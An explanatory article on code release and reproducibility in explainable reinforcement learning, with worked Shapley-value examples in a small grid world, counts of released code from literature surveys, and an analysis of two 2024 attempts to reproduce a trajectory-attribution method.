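# Code release and reproducibility in explainable reinforcement learning

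## Explainable reinforcement learning and what its papers can release

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action in its environment and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state the agent can encounter. In much current work the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why the agent chooses a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that tries to make such behaviour understandable to people. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace interest in XRL to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. By 2026 the field was large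 enough for Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, to review more than 250 papers.

Some XRL researchers publish the code, trained agents and data behind their papers, while others publish only the paper. How much this matters depends on what goes into an explanation.

### A grid world with six squares

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use a grid two squares wide and three tall. Each square is a state, which the agent observes as two features, the column x and the row y. Squares 1 and 2 form the bottom row, squares 3 and 4 form the middle row, and the top two squares are goals. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability and can go North, South, East or West. Every action gives a reward of −1, and entering a goal adds 10. The return is the sum of rewards from a square to the end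 of the episode. The best policy is to go North everywhere, which gives a return of 8 from the bottom row (two moves, so 10 − 2) and 9 from the middle row.

A learning algorithm starts without knowing any of this. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

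Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards (in this grid γ is 1, so there is no discount). Early in training the agent has to try moves more or less at random, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. Runs with different seeds can produce different agents, especially when a network with random starting weights replaces the table of estimates.

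### Readable policies and explanations after the fact

One family of XRL methods produces interpretable policies, which a person can read directly. A simple example is "Go North", but for harder tasks the policy might be a set of rules, an equation, a short program or a small decision tree. CUSTARD, a method that Milani and colleagues describe, gives the agent extra actions for building a decision tree, such as choosing which feature a branch splits on, so the trained policy is already a tree.

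The other family leaves the policy unchanged and produces post-hoc explanations of it. A well-known example, by Greydanus and colleagues in 2018, explains agents that play from images. It blurs one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the policy's output changes. Patches where blurring changes the output a lot appear bright on a saliency map, an image of what most affected the agent's choice.

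Some methods, such as VIPER (2018), can produce either an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation. VIPER fits decision trees to the actions a trained network picks, sampling more heavily the states where a bad action would do the most harm. The tree is an interpretable policy if engineers deploy it. If they keep the network and use the tree to describe it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and its fidelity (how closely it matches what the network does) becomes the main concern. Milani and colleagues point out that even a good tree explains the approximation and not the original policy. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable stand-in to an opaque one.

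Researchers have not agreed on the vocabulary. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation after training. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "interpretation" for the content and "explanation" for the form in which a user sees it.

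### What a paper can release

An artefact here is anything published with a paper that other people can run or reuse. XRL papers can release more kinds of artefact than most machine-learning papers because they involve both an agent and a method for explaining it.

| Artefact | What it contains | What an outsider cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The learning algorithm, its settings and its seeds | Make more agents of the same kind, to see whether the explanation holds beyond the one in the paper |
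| Explainer code | The program that takes an agent and a state and returns an explanation | Apply the method to another agent without guessing at settings the paper leaves out |
| Trained agents | The finished policies with their weights | Examine the very agent that the authors explained |
| Environment version | The exact rules, rewards and starting states, and the software release | Rule out a changed task as the cause of a different result |
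| Recorded trajectories | Logs of the states, actions and rewards in past episodes | Check which episodes the authors picked, or recompute averages over the states their agent visited |
| User-study materials | Instructions, questions, the explanations on display, anonymised answers | Give the same test to new participants, or reanalyse the old answers |

Some of these can replace others. Anyone with the trained agent and the environment can record new trajectories. Training code is a weaker substitute for the agent, because retraining may produce a different agent unless the seeds, software and hardware all match. Nothing can replace the user-study materials, but most papers have none to release. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within XRL, only 55 included a user study.

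### Two layers that can each go wrong

A post-hoc explanation is the output of an explainer E applied to a policy π in a state s, written E(π, s). In Vouros's fuller version, a local explanation depends on the agent's own models, the current state, the environment and a separate "explanation logic". Two teams that disagree about why an agent did something may therefore have different agents, different explainers, or both, whereas in ordinary RL they only have to reproduce the agent.

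Shapley values make the point with numbers. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In XRL the players are the features. The explainer works out a value v for every subset of features, standing for the outcome when the agent or an observer knows only those. It then credits each feature with the average change it makes on joining, over all the orders in which the features could join. With two features there are two orders, so the credit for y is

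φ(y) = ½ [v(y) − v(none)] + ½ [v(x, y) − v(x)]

Suppose the agent that always goes North is in square 1, and v is the return that an observer would predict. An observer who knows neither coordinate averages over the four squares where the agent spends its time and predicts 8.5. Learning that y = 1 limits the average to the bottom row and lowers the prediction to 8. Learning only that x = 1 leaves squares 1 and 3, so the prediction stays at 8.5 until the observer also learns y, when it falls to 8. Learning y changes the prediction by −0.5 in both cases, so y receives −0.5 and x receives 0.

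Now let v be the return the agent would actually earn if it saw only some of its features in square 1. It goes North whatever it sees, so the return is 8 for every subset and both features receive 0.

So one team reports that the row lowers the return and another reports that it makes no difference, even though both study the same agent in the same square, call their method Shapley values, and make no arithmetic errors. Beechey and colleagues argue that the −0.5 explains the value function as a predictor, and that only the 0 bears on how well the agent performs. If a paper neither defines v nor comes with code, readers cannot tell which of the two quantities its authors computed.

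The explanations can also differ because the agents do. Suppose the second team stopped training a little early and got an agent, invented here for illustration, that goes East from square 1 and North from everywhere else. Its average return is 7.5 instead of 8. Both agents go North from square 2, and both teams explain this move with another explainer that Beechey and colleagues define. Here v is the probability of going North, averaged over the squares the agent visits that fit the known features. For the first agent that probability is always 1, so x and y get no credit. The second agent spends a fifth of its moves in square 1 and two-fifths each in squares 2 and 4. Its v is 0.8 with no features known, 2/3 with y alone, and 1 with x alone or with both. That gives x a credit of about 0.27 and y about −0.07. The action and the explainer are the same, but the explanations differ because the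 second agent goes East from square 1.

Even agents that behave identically may not be interchangeable. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies that were trained to imitate the same expert data and verified to have identical observable behaviour, but whose internal representations differed. The explainers in the grid example could not distinguish such policies, since they use only what the agent does in states it visits. An explainer that reads a network's internals could well return different answers for them. Outside RL, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) compared explanations across models in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that the tuning of the models and the choice of metric both affected the comparison.

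The boundary between the layers is not entirely clear. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) imagine a vehicle that turns right at a junction where a road sign shows an arrow and a distance. If the vehicle would follow the arrow when it could see it and otherwise guess, the arrow receives a credit of 0.5 and the distance 0. If the vehicle could also work out the turn from the distance, each receives 0.25. The trained policy covers only the case where the vehicle sees the whole sign, so what the vehicle would do with part of the sign hidden has to be assumed. In a post-hoc method, that assumption is part of the explainer.

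Explainer code also records how researchers approximated Shapley values. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that exact values need a calculation for every subset of features, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features. Two features have four subsets, while the 16 features of the 4 × 4 Minesweeper board that Beechey and colleagues also study have 65,536. For larger problems, researchers draw random samples or train another model to predict the values, and either method gives the explainer its own settings and random seeds.

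The environment affects both layers. If the grid gains one row and the agent keeps going North, the returns from the three rows below the goal become 7, 8 and 9. The predictive explainer then gives y a credit of −1 in the bottom row instead of −0.5, even though neither the policy's rule nor the explainer has changed.

When a policy is readable from the start, such as a tree or a rule, the policy is itself the explanation, so the two layers become one. This removes one source of disagreement, but any variation in training directly affects the explanation. When the layers are separate, releasing the trained agent lets an outsider hold π fixed and vary the explainer, and releasing the explainer code lets them hold the explainer fixed and vary π. If a team releases neither, others cannot tell which layer caused a mismatch.

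### Reruns and reimplementations

There are two basic ways to repeat a computational study. A rerun uses the original authors' code to check whether it produces the reported results. In a reimplementation, researchers write new code for the method from the paper's description and use it to test the claims.

A successful rerun confirms that the published code produces the published numbers, but it also repeats any bugs, such as an explainer that averages over the wrong states. A reimplementation is less likely to share the bug, so its success is better evidence for the paper's claim. If it fails, the claim may be wrong, or whoever wrote the reimplementation may have misunderstood the paper, and without the original code there is often no way to find out which. Mixed cases are common because the field studies both an agent and an explainer. A team might run the released explainer on an agent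 it trained itself, which is a rerun of E on a new π.

The first two calculations above are a very small reimplementation. They need only the description of the grid that Beechey and colleagues print in their appendix. Beechey and colleagues also link to their code, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun it. To allow the same kind of reimplementation for a network that plays from screen images, a paper would have to print the network's weights.

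The words "reproducible" and "replicable" are used inconsistently in this literature. Some authors call a result reproducible when the original code yields it again and replicable when independent work does. Others reverse the two meanings, and many treat the words as synonyms.

### Three senses of progress

Whether code release helps XRL to progress depends on what one counts as progress, and there are at least three candidates.

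One reason to release code is that researchers compare new methods with old ones. A fair comparison changes only the explainer and keeps the agent and task fixed, so it requires a working version of the old method and an agent that both methods can be applied to. Saulières lists the lack of a unified way to compare methods among the field's shortcomings, and Vouros asked for concise experimental protocols so that researchers could compare approaches. Released code does not provide such a protocol, but a protocol probably wouldn't work without it.

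Progress can also mean that other people confirm a claim by rerunning the original experiment or reimplementing it. For this, the trained agent may matter as much as the code, for the reasons described in the grid world example.

The last sense is that later work builds on earlier work, by extending a method or using it as a component. This can happen well before the other two. SHAP is a popular software package that approximates Shapley values for machine-learning models in general. Beechey and colleagues cite eight papers that applied it directly to an RL agent's policy or value function, in applications such as traffic signals and power grids. They judge this use incorrect or incomplete. The package's approximations treat features as independent, which an agent's features often are not, and the researchers had not worked out what the resulting numbers mean for an agent that acts over time.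 Easy access to the software probably helped them write those papers, but it did not establish that the method suited RL.

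## Counts of released code and of comparisons between methods

The most detailed record of code release in XRL is a literature review, *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), which covers 189 studies and marks whether each had open-source code and a user study. Its tables have 187 rows because some studies share a row. Adding up the ticks gives 62 rows with code, or 33%.

Bekkemoen searched five databases for papers, nearly all from 2017 to mid-2022, whose title or abstract combined "reinforcement learning" with a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent". After two rounds of screening, 136 studies remained, and following citations from those in both directions added another 53. Studies had to be peer-reviewed, written in English, concerned with a single agent and motivated by explainability. The share with code rises every year:

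| Year of publication | Studies | With code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2018 | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| 2019 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| 2020 | 34 | 11 | 32% |
| 2021 | 58 | 21 | 36% |
| 2022 (part of the year) | 39 | 17 | 44% |

The early years have too few studies to say much on their own, but the direction is consistent.

The share of rows with released code also varies by type of method. It is 44% (8 of 18) for agents with readable policies, 39% (24 of 61) for agents with a built-in explanation mechanism, and 28% (30 of 108) for post-hoc methods. Chance could account for a gap this small. If the gap is real, it's unfortunate, because post-hoc methods are the ones where an outsider who gets a different result has to work out whether the agent or the explainer caused it.

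### What a tick in the table means

A tick can mean very different things. Most of the links lead to a GitHub repository, but one leads to a single Python file inside a company's robotics project, another to a university data archive, and three to files that authors attached to their submissions for peer review. The tables give the same repository link for two studies by different teams, which looks like a mistake. They also have no column for trained agents, so a paper that released only its training code gets the same tick as one that also released the trained agent.

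The 33% figure could be wrong in either direction. It is too low if Bekkemoen missed some repositories or if researchers released code after the review. It may be too high as an estimate for the whole field because more than a quarter of the studies were found by following citations, which favours cited papers, and papers with code may attract more citations. Excluding work that was not peer reviewed could have raised or lowered the figure.

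### Counting code in the rest of AI

In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) point readers to an online list where they collect and categorise open-source XRL code. The list is useful for finding a program to run, but it can't show what share of XRL papers release code, because it leaves out the papers without it. Calculating that share requires fixing the set of papers first and then looking for their code, as Bekkemoen did.

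The same difficulty affects work on AI in general. *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (2022) lists several earlier efforts. Färber analysed 2,955 GitHub repositories belonging to papers, a large sample that again excludes papers without released code. Vandewalle compared papers in an image-processing journal from 2004–2006 with papers from 2017 and found a 10% increase in the number with available code. Papers With Code, a website that matched papers to repositories and sorted them by topic, made this kind of search much easier, but a missing link there could mean either that no code had been released or that nobody had added the link.

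*What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and Tao, 2023) found that the percentage of papers with code at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021. In Bekkemoen's tables, the share of XRL papers with code rose from 17% in 2017 to 36% in 2021, so XRL seems to have followed the same upward trend. Conference policies that encourage code release may be part of the reason. Because the doubling is a ratio, it doesn't show whether XRL releases more or less code than the rest of machine learning.

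Bekkemoen's count stops in 2022, and individual later papers can't extend it. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has its code on GitHub, and *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has code in its supplementary material. Both disclose this in a checklist from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which asks whether a paper gives open access to data and code with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Because the question is standard, someone could collect the answers from every XRL paper at the conference and calculate the share that are "Yes". Authors have little reason to overstate, since "No" is an acceptable answer. The answers would still be self-reported, though, and the count would miss the many XRL papers that appear elsewhere.

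### What is known about comparisons

Bekkemoen's tables have no column for whether a study tested its explanations against another method's, so they can't show directly whether methods without released code get fewer comparisons.

Both surveys count user studies. Saulières started from the papers in 12 earlier surveys, added XRL papers that those papers cited, and searched Google Scholar for more, through 2024. Of the 238 papers he places within XRL, 55 (23%) have a user study. Bekkemoen ticks 42 of 187, or 22%. The two samples overlap, so some agreement is to be expected. A user study also doesn't necessarily compare methods, because researchers can show participants one kind of explanation and ask whether it helped.

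Bekkemoen's recommendations provide some indirect evidence that released code is not essential for other researchers to take up a method. The review recommends 20 methods to practitioners, chosen mainly for having "stood the test of time", meaning that other researchers have extended them or used them as baselines. Only seven of the 20 (35%) have code, almost exactly the share among all the studies. Of the 11 recommended methods from 2017 to 2019, which researchers have had the longest time to build on, just one has a tick for code.

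VIPER, the tree-fitting method, has no tick, yet Bekkemoen describes it as a baseline for many studies. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method that summarises an agent's behaviour by showing people important moments from it, also has no tick, though many studies have extended it. A 2019 method by Juozapaitis and colleagues, which explains an action by splitting the expected reward into parts, has no tick either, though most of the later work in its category extends it or takes inspiration from it.

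I think the natural reading would be that a clear idea can spread without its original program.

VIPER's procedure is short enough that a competent programmer can write a version from the paper. A cross in the table also doesn't prove that code was unavailable, because Bekkemoen may have missed a repository, the original team may have shared files privately, or someone else may have published a reimplementation. These cases suggest that others can use a method without an official public release, but they don't show that release makes no difference, since VIPER might have had more comparisons if its code had been officially released.

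### Would missing code be enough to prevent comparisons?

Authors who want to compare a new method with an old one need only one suitable rival. Suppose each earlier method has a one-in-three chance of public code, roughly the rate in Bekkemoen's tables, and that the chances are independent. With n suitable rivals, the probability that at least one has code is

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

This is 33% for one rival, 70% for three and 91% for six, so missing code should matter a great deal in a small group of methods and much less in a large one.

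Nineteen rows in the tables describe methods that, like VIPER, fit a decision tree to an existing agent. Five of these have code, one from 2018 and the others from 2021 and 2022, so an author working on such trees had one public method to compare against in 2020 and five by late 2022. By then, a lack of public code could hardly explain why a paper on trees made no comparison. Bekkemoen found only five methods that let an agent announce what it intends to do, which are meant for people working alongside robots. Only two of them have code, both from 2022, so anyone who wanted a baseline before then had to write it or ask for it.

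Small groups are common because XRL methods explain different things. Saulières counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. A team with a new method for sequences therefore has few similar methods to compare it with, even counting those without released code.

### Missing measures

Researchers with two working programs still need a way to decide which explanation is better. Qing and colleagues agree with Saulières that the field has no standard way to do this. They add that many researchers treat explainability as subjective and needing no closer attention.

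Some measures apply only to certain types of explanation. Saulières describes four that Rosenfeld proposed in 2021: the difference in performance between the opaque model and the readable model that replaces it, the simplicity of the readable model, the number of elements used in the explanation, and the stability of the explainer. The performance difference is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which can play the game in place of the network. It has no meaning for a saliency map, which can't play the game, so it can't be used to compare the two methods even if the code for both is released.

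A well-chosen task can avoid the problem for methods of one type. Wäldchen and colleagues (2022), whose work Saulières also describes, compared several feature-importance methods using the board game Connect4. They gave a player only the squares that an explainer had marked as important and measured how often it won. An explainer that marks the squares that matter should lead to more wins. The win rate puts every method on the same scale, but it tests whether the marked squares are useful for playing well, and these may not be the squares that influenced the original agent. XRL-Bench, a later benchmark, also covers feature-importance methods.

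User studies are also hard to compare without some standardisation, as Bekkemoen points out. If one team asks participants to predict an agent's next move and another asks how much they trust it, the scores can't be compared. Sharing the questions and instructions would help more here than sharing the explainer's code.

### Methods tied to one kind of agent or task

Another explanation is that many methods don't work on the agents that other methods were built for. Bekkemoen notes that developers often tailor visual-analytics systems, which are interactive tools for inspecting an agent, to one algorithm or one set of games. DQNViz, from 2019, works on deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the Q-values of Q-learning. DRLViz was built as a separate system in 2020 because earlier ones couldn't interpret agents with memory, so even full access to their code would not have allowed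 a comparison on those agents. Saliency maps are limited to agents that receive images.

The studies also use many different tasks. The most obvious shared environment is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, but only 35 of Bekkemoen's 187 rows list it, and two studies that use it may pick different games. The tables also include agents that control cranes, regulate blood glucose, dock ships, set traffic lights, and cook and serve hot dogs. Comparing an explanation method built for ship docking with one built for traffic lights would mean adapting at least one of them to a new environment. Public code would reduce that work but not eliminate it, because adapting a program is usually easier than writing it again.

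These explanations can reinforce each other. A researcher who expects no agreed measure or common task has less reason to prepare code for others to compare against, so the lack of comparisons could be a cause of missing code as well as an effect.

### Data that would separate the causes

To tell the causes apart, someone would have to look at pairs of papers: a new method, and each earlier method that its authors could reasonably have compared it with. For every pair, the dataset would need to record:

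- whether the new paper made the comparison, and whether it used the original code or a reimplementation
- whether the earlier method's code was public at the time, which a later check of the link can't establish
- whether both methods explain the same thing, and whether an accepted measure exists for it
- whether both can run on the same type of agent and in the same environment

If missing code is the main obstacle, then among pairs that match on target, measure and task, authors would choose methods with public code far more often. Decision trees would be a good place to start. Five of the 19 tree methods have code, so if authors ignored code and could have chosen any of the 19, about a quarter of their baselines would come from those five. A much higher share would suggest that code matters, though VIPER's popularity is evidence against this. If the main obstacle is the lack of an agreed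 measure, comparisons would be rare even between methods with public code, and would become more common once researchers agree on one. If the methods are too specialised, comparisons would cluster among papers that use the same environment and type of agent.

Methods whose code came out a year or two after the paper would be especially informative. The method stays the same, so a jump in comparisons soon after the release would be hard to attribute to anything but the release, unless the authors released the code because interest was already growing.

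The analysis would also have to account for differences between teams. In Bekkemoen's tables, 18 of the 42 rows with a user study have code (43%), compared with 44 of the 145 without one (30%). The difference could be due to chance, but it could also arise if teams with more time and money evaluate their methods more thoroughly and tidy up their code for release. Such teams might well run more comparisons too, in which case papers with code would contain more comparisons even if releasing the code had no effect.

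## Attempts to repeat published studies

In 2024, two teams each tried to repeat the XRL study *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* by Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023). Both had the original code for only its simplest environment and had to write the rest themselves, so their attempts allow a comparison of repeating the same method with and without the original code.

### Tracing a decision back to training data

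Saliency maps and Shapley values explain an action by identifying features of the current state. Deshmukh and colleagues instead look for the recorded trajectories in the agent's training data that are responsible for the action. Their agents learn by offline RL, which means that they train only on a fixed set of these recordings and don't act in the environment until training is over.

Ideally it would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal would have led the agent to act differently. An exact search would mean retraining the agent for every possible subset. The simplest environment has 60 trajectories and therefore 2⁶⁰ subsets, about a billion billion, so the method groups the trajectories first. It has five steps:

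1. **Encode each trajectory.** A neural network of the kind that processes text turns every observation, action and reward into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the trajectory's embedding, a numerical summary of what happened in it.
2. **Cluster the embeddings.** An algorithm called X-means puts similar trajectories together and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. **Summarise whole datasets.** Adding up the embeddings of all the trajectories in a dataset and dividing by a constant M gives a list s. A softmax function then turns s into positive numbers that add up to 1, with a "temperature" τ that controls how evenly they are spread: dₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ). The method calculates d for the full data and again for the data without each cluster.
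4. **Retrain.** For each cluster, a new agent trains on the data without that cluster. The algorithm, starting weights and settings all stay the same.
5. **Attribute the decision.** In the state of interest, the method looks up the action that each retrained agent would take and keeps the agents whose action is furthest from the original one. Among these it picks the agent whose training data changed least, measured by the Wasserstein distance between the two versions of d (roughly, how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other). The cluster missing from that agent's data is the explanation.

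The simplest environment, Grid-World, is a maze with a reward of +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for lava and −0.1 for every other move. X-means finds ten clusters in its data. Suppose the original agent goes right in some square, the agents retrained without cluster 3, 4 or 6 go up, and the other retrained agents still go right. The published data distances for those three clusters are 0.0111, 0.0042 and 0.0005, so the method attributes the decision to cluster 6, which has the smallest distance.

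In the published results, cluster 6 receives 50% of the attributions in Grid-World, cluster 3 receives 37.5%, cluster 4 receives 12.5% and the other seven receive none. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight decisions.

The method takes a lot of computation to repeat because of the retraining. Besides the ten extra agents for Grid-World, Deshmukh and colleagues trained eight for Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, and ten for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Their appendix adds a second Atari game, Breakout, with 11 clusters.

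### What the first team could and couldn't confirm

Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* by identifying four claims in the paper and testing each. They rebuilt the Grid-World experiment from the original authors' partial code, wrote the code for Seaquest, HalfCheetah and Breakout from scratch, and added another Atari game, Q*Bert.

| Claim | Evidence in the original paper | Result for Sadek and colleagues |
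|---|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the expected return from the starting state | Estimates for the original and retrained agents | Partly holds, but fails on HalfCheetah and Q*Bert |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a high-level pattern | Examples such as "falling into the lava" | Partly holds, with further tests of other encoders and clustering algorithms |
| Trajectories far from the current state can influence a decision | Illustrated examples | Partly holds, with a new numerical measure as further support |
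| People can identify the trajectories behind a decision | A study with ten participants | Not supported, because the original study was too limited |

On Grid-World, most of their measurements were close to the published ones, except for the Wasserstein distance. Their summary gives means of 0.030 and 0.110 for it, but the ten distances in the detailed tables average 0.122 in the original paper and 0.205 in the repetition. The gap is therefore less than twofold, rather than nearly fourfold. The mean is also a poor summary of these distances, because Deshmukh and colleagues rescaled them to make the largest equal 1, and that one cluster contributes 0.100 of the 0.122.

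The Seaquest results differed more. Sadek and colleagues blame missing hyperparameters (settings that researchers fix before training), changes in the game versions, and their own limited computing power.

The first of these complaints can be confirmed from the paper, which gives learning rates and batch sizes for Seaquest and HalfCheetah but no value for M or the softmax temperature. The temperature affects how much d changes when a cluster is removed. In an invented example, a dataset's summary s is (1, 0), and removing a cluster changes it to (0.8, 0). At a temperature of 1, the first entry of d falls from 0.73 to 0.69. At a temperature of 0.1, the fall is more than a hundred times smaller, and the entry rounds to 1.00 both before and after. Rescaling removes any factor that all the clusters share, but the temperature affects some clusters more than others, so it can change which cluster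 the method identifies as responsible.

The results matched where the team had code and differed where it did not, but Grid-World is also by far the easiest environment to match. It is small and has only four actions, and retraining an agent in it takes very little compute. Results on an Atari game might have differed even with the original code, particularly if the game itself had changed.

### Problems that were visible in the original paper

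The failure of the claim about fewer trajectories probably wasn't the fault of the new code. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's estimated value matches or exceeds those of the retrained agents in all three main environments. Their own tables contradict this:

| Environment | Estimated value for the original agent | Retrained agents with a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-World | 0.306 | 0 of 10 |
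| Seaquest | 86.0 | 2 of 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 131.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Breakout | 1.46 | 2 of 11 |

Sadek and colleagues found that the claim failed on HalfCheetah, which contradicts the text of the original paper but matches its numbers. Any careful reader could have noticed the mismatch between the text and the numbers without running any experiments.

The exceptions may not be evidence against the attribution method. One of the two Seaquest clusters whose removal raised the estimate consists of "submarine bursts", in which the submarine hits an enemy and explodes. An agent might well do better without some of the recorded failures. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the higher estimates, as the tables give one estimate per agent and no spread over seeds.

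Deshmukh and colleagues trained their Seaquest agents with two algorithms to find out whether attributions depend on the training algorithm. For each algorithm, they report how often each retrained agent chose a different action from the original agent. The eight figures for one algorithm match the eight for the other to four decimal places, which is almost impossible for agents trained separately. The estimated values and the attributions differ between the two tables, so the most likely explanation is that someone copied a column by mistake. Checking this would require the Seaquest code or the logs of the original runs.

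The paper also does not specify how to measure the distance between two actions, which the last step of the method requires. For joystick moves, the obvious choice is 0 if the moves are the same and 1 if they differ. Every agent that chooses a different move from the original agent would then tie for the greatest action distance, and the method would select the one with the smallest data distance.

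In Seaquest, cluster 5 has the smallest data distance, and the agent retrained without it disagrees with the original agent 93% of the time. Cluster 5 should therefore receive around 93% of the attributions, but the published figure is 31%. Either Deshmukh and colleagues used a finer measure of distance, or they chose very unusual decisions to explain. A programmer who used the obvious measure would be following the text faithfully but would get a different explanation for most decisions. It is unclear whether this contributed to the mismatch on Seaquest, but a few lines of released code would show which measure the study used.

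### A second team with a different verdict

The other repetition, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* by Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), also started with the original code for Grid-World. The team reimplemented the method for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. They also ranked the trajectories within each cluster, tried another way of clustering, and expanded the human study.

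Sadek and colleagues found that three of the claims partly held, but Feng and colleagues conclude that their results, in both the repetition and the additional experiments, affirm the effectiveness of the method. These verdicts don't necessarily conflict, because a method can be effective in the sense of picking out trajectories that do influence a decision, even if removing data sometimes raises an agent's estimated value. But anyone counting successful repetitions would probably record one study as a success and the other as a partial success, although both tested the same paper with the same released code.

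The two teams agree most closely on the human study. Deshmukh and colleagues recruited ten people who fully understood Grid-World. In one task, participants saw a move and chose the trajectory they thought best explained it. They chose one of the method's trajectories 70% of the time. In the other task, they marked every trajectory that seemed relevant. Nine of the ten marked one of the method's two trajectories, but participants marked the other no more often than a randomly chosen one.

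The 70% is hard to interpret. The chart for the second task shows four options, two of them from the method. If the first task had the same mix, random guessing would have scored 50%, and ten people are too few to establish much of a difference from that. The study's design also made it hard for the method to fail. Deshmukh and colleagues treat agreement with the method as a sign that it works. They treat the 30% disagreement as people failing to identify the real influences on the agent, and so as evidence that people need such a tool. The 30% could equally mean that the method picked the wrong trajectory.

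Feng and colleagues found in their expanded study that people had more trouble interpreting the explanations in more complex environments. The questions, the trajectories shown and the individual answers would have been more useful to either team here than code for the agents, which would have helped little.

### Has anyone built on the method?

Sadek and colleagues wrote that no later work had built on the method, and they thought the main reason was the lack of public code. Both claims need some qualification.

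Some of Deshmukh and colleagues' code was public. The abstract of their conference paper has no link to it, but the revision they posted in January 2024 links to a GitHub repository. Both repetition teams mention code only for Grid-World, so the release was probably incomplete when they did their work. In a table like Bekkemoen's, which has a single tick for code, the paper would have looked the same as one with all its code released.

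*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of research. It describes a growing interest in attributing decisions to trajectories, but argues that attributing a decision to an entire long trajectory is too coarse because the trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours. Its method divides the recordings into segments of meaningful behaviour and attributes an action to those segments. The code is public.

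*TREX* (2026) applies trajectory attribution to agents that must balance several objectives at once, and also groups trajectories into clusters. Its review of earlier work describes a method that repeatedly trains smaller policies with particular trajectories removed and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing ones. This matches the fourth and fifth steps of Deshmukh and colleagues' method.

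The idea did spread, as VIPER's did, but it is less clear whether anyone has used the original program or compared a new method against it on the same agents. Incomplete code may have slowed such work, but there are other plausible reasons. The method needs a new agent for every cluster, which is a lot of computation for a baseline. Deshmukh and colleagues also listed the lack of benchmarks and comparable methods among the limitations of their work, and complete code would not have supplied either.

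### Repetitions in larger numbers

One paper can't show how much difference code usually makes. Organised attempts to repeat machine-learning papers have been under way for some years. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the community-wide challenge that NeurIPS added in 2019. Two studies have measured how often such attempts succeed.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at any code their authors had released. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as a success if more than 75% of its experiments supported the original conclusion.

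That's fairly encouraging for papers without code, since a determined programmer could get most of them to work from the text. But the 255 papers are ones Raff had tried to implement, so they may not be typical. The text also wasn't always enough, since Raff's success rate rose to 84% after contact with the original authors, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024).

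Gundersen and colleagues compared papers with and without code. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and excluded eight that needed data or hardware they could not obtain. They limited work on each of the remaining 22 to 40 hours and did not contact the authors. They ran the existing code if a paper had public code and data, and wrote their own if it had only data.

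Six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) were reproduced at least in part, compared with five of the 15 with data alone (33%). With so few papers, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if code made no difference.

The published table also doesn't quite agree with the headline figures. It marks five of the seven papers with code as full or partial successes. The sixth is presumably a paper that the table marks as failed even though none of its completed experiments failed. The table has one full success in total, while the abstract counts six.

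Of the 15 attempts on papers without code, five were partial successes, five failed, and five produced no result. The table lists lack of time among the causes for ten of the 15. The 33% figure is therefore closer to a measure of what a competent team can achieve in a working week, and it does not mean that the other two-thirds of the papers were wrong. It is still relevant to XRL, because a researcher who wants to use an old method as a baseline is unlikely to spend longer than that on it.

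Some attempts failed even when the code was available. For one of the seven papers, Gundersen and colleagues completed about 24 of the 31 experiments, and none matched the published results. They also cite a study of eight natural language processing papers, in which a team with open code and data succeeded only 25% of the time.

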